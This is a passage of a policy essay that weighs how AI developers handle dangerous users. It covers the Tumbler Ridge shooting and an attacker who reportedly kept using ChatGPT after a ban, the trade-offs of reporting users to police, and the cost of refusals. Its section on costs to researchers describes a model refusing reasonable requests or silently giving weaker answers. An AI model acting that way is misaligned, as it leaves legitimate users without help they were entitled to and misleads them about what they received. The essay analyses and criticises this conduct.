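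OpenAI's ban on the attacker's account apparently didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) covers a Mother Jones investigation indicating that the attacker was using it again afterwards.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged the conversations and failed to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The public record is incomplete, partly because OpenAI is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, The Canadian Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

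A stricter threshold for technical answers might have made little difference, since a shooting requires much less technical help than a biological or chemical attack. The conversations mattered more as evidence of intent. Eight months of warning is realistic, since the lone attackers studied by Lindekilde and colleagues planned for an average of four to ten months, depending on the group. A report at the time of the ban could therefore have reached police in time for them to act.

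OpenAI may have had little reason to think bans were failing. In the 1,000-starter example with the wide spread, only about 17 people persist for eight months. Nearly everyone a company bans would therefore lose interest without hurting anyone, whether or not the ban had any effect. To judge the decision fairly, outsiders would need to know how many other users OpenAI had banned for similar conversations and what those users did afterward.

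Reporting more people produces more false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom intend harm. A broad policy that reports half of these 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the other users would produce 500 correct reports and about 10,000 mistaken ones. A narrow policy that reports a fifth of the 1,000 and one in a million of the others would produce 200 correct reports and 100 mistaken ones, but would miss 800 people who intend harm.

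The broad policy could still be worthwhile. Suppose a mistaken report does $20,000 of harm, and a correct one gives police an even chance of preventing an attack that would kill eight people. At $10 million per death, reporting is justified if more than about 1 in 2,000 of the people reported would otherwise attack. If one in twenty of the 500 would have attacked, the rate under the broad policy is 1 in 420.

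This calculation favours reporting too strongly if police can't investigate 10,000 extra cases properly. It also leaves out people who would stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot for fear of a police visit, including some whom the chatbot might have persuaded to get help. A developer could reduce both problems by having trained staff review each case and report only those with signs of a specific plan or target. But only about a third of the lone attackers in the study by Schuurman and colleagues revealed a specific plan, so this policy would miss many attackers.

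### Costs to researchers and ordinary users

The harm caused by refusals rarely gets news coverage. Anthropic lists ways Claude can be too cautious, such as refusing a reasonable request because of an unlikely harm, assuming bad intent or judging a question by superficial features. It also objects to giving a weaker answer without telling the user. A safety officer who doesn't know that an answer is incomplete may not look elsewhere, and could make a dangerous mistake by relying on it.

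The average cost of a refusal can hide large losses for a few people. Suppose that 990,000 of the million askers are curious and would each lose $1 from a refusal, while 10,000 are researchers who would each lose $500. Refusing everyone would cost about $6 million. In the persistence example, refusing everyone prevents 0.27 deaths, valued at $2.7 million, so the developer should answer.

Trusted access changes the result. Suppose 9,000 of the researchers pass a check that costs $50 each, and everyone else still gets a refusal.

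| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost to legitimate users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse everyone | $2.7 million | $5.99 million | −$3.29 million |
| Trusted access, no attacker passes | $2.7 million | $1.94 million | $0.76 million |
| Trusted access, the persistent attacker passes | $0.9 million | $1.94 million | −$1.04 million |

Trusted access is the best of these policies if it keeps out the one persistent attacker, and worse than answering everyone if it doesn't. A developer should therefore test whether its checks would stop a qualified person with bad intentions, as well as the public. The 1,000 researchers who don't pass still lose $500 each, and they are likely to include students, people at small institutions and people in countries where the developer can't verify credentials.

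Public tests of terrorist misuse give developers little incentive to avoid refusing legitimate questions. Every request in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect refusal rate. To set a threshold, a developer also needs the refusal rate for legitimate questions on the same subjects, preferably written by people who work on those subjects, and an estimate of how much each refusal hindered the person who asked.
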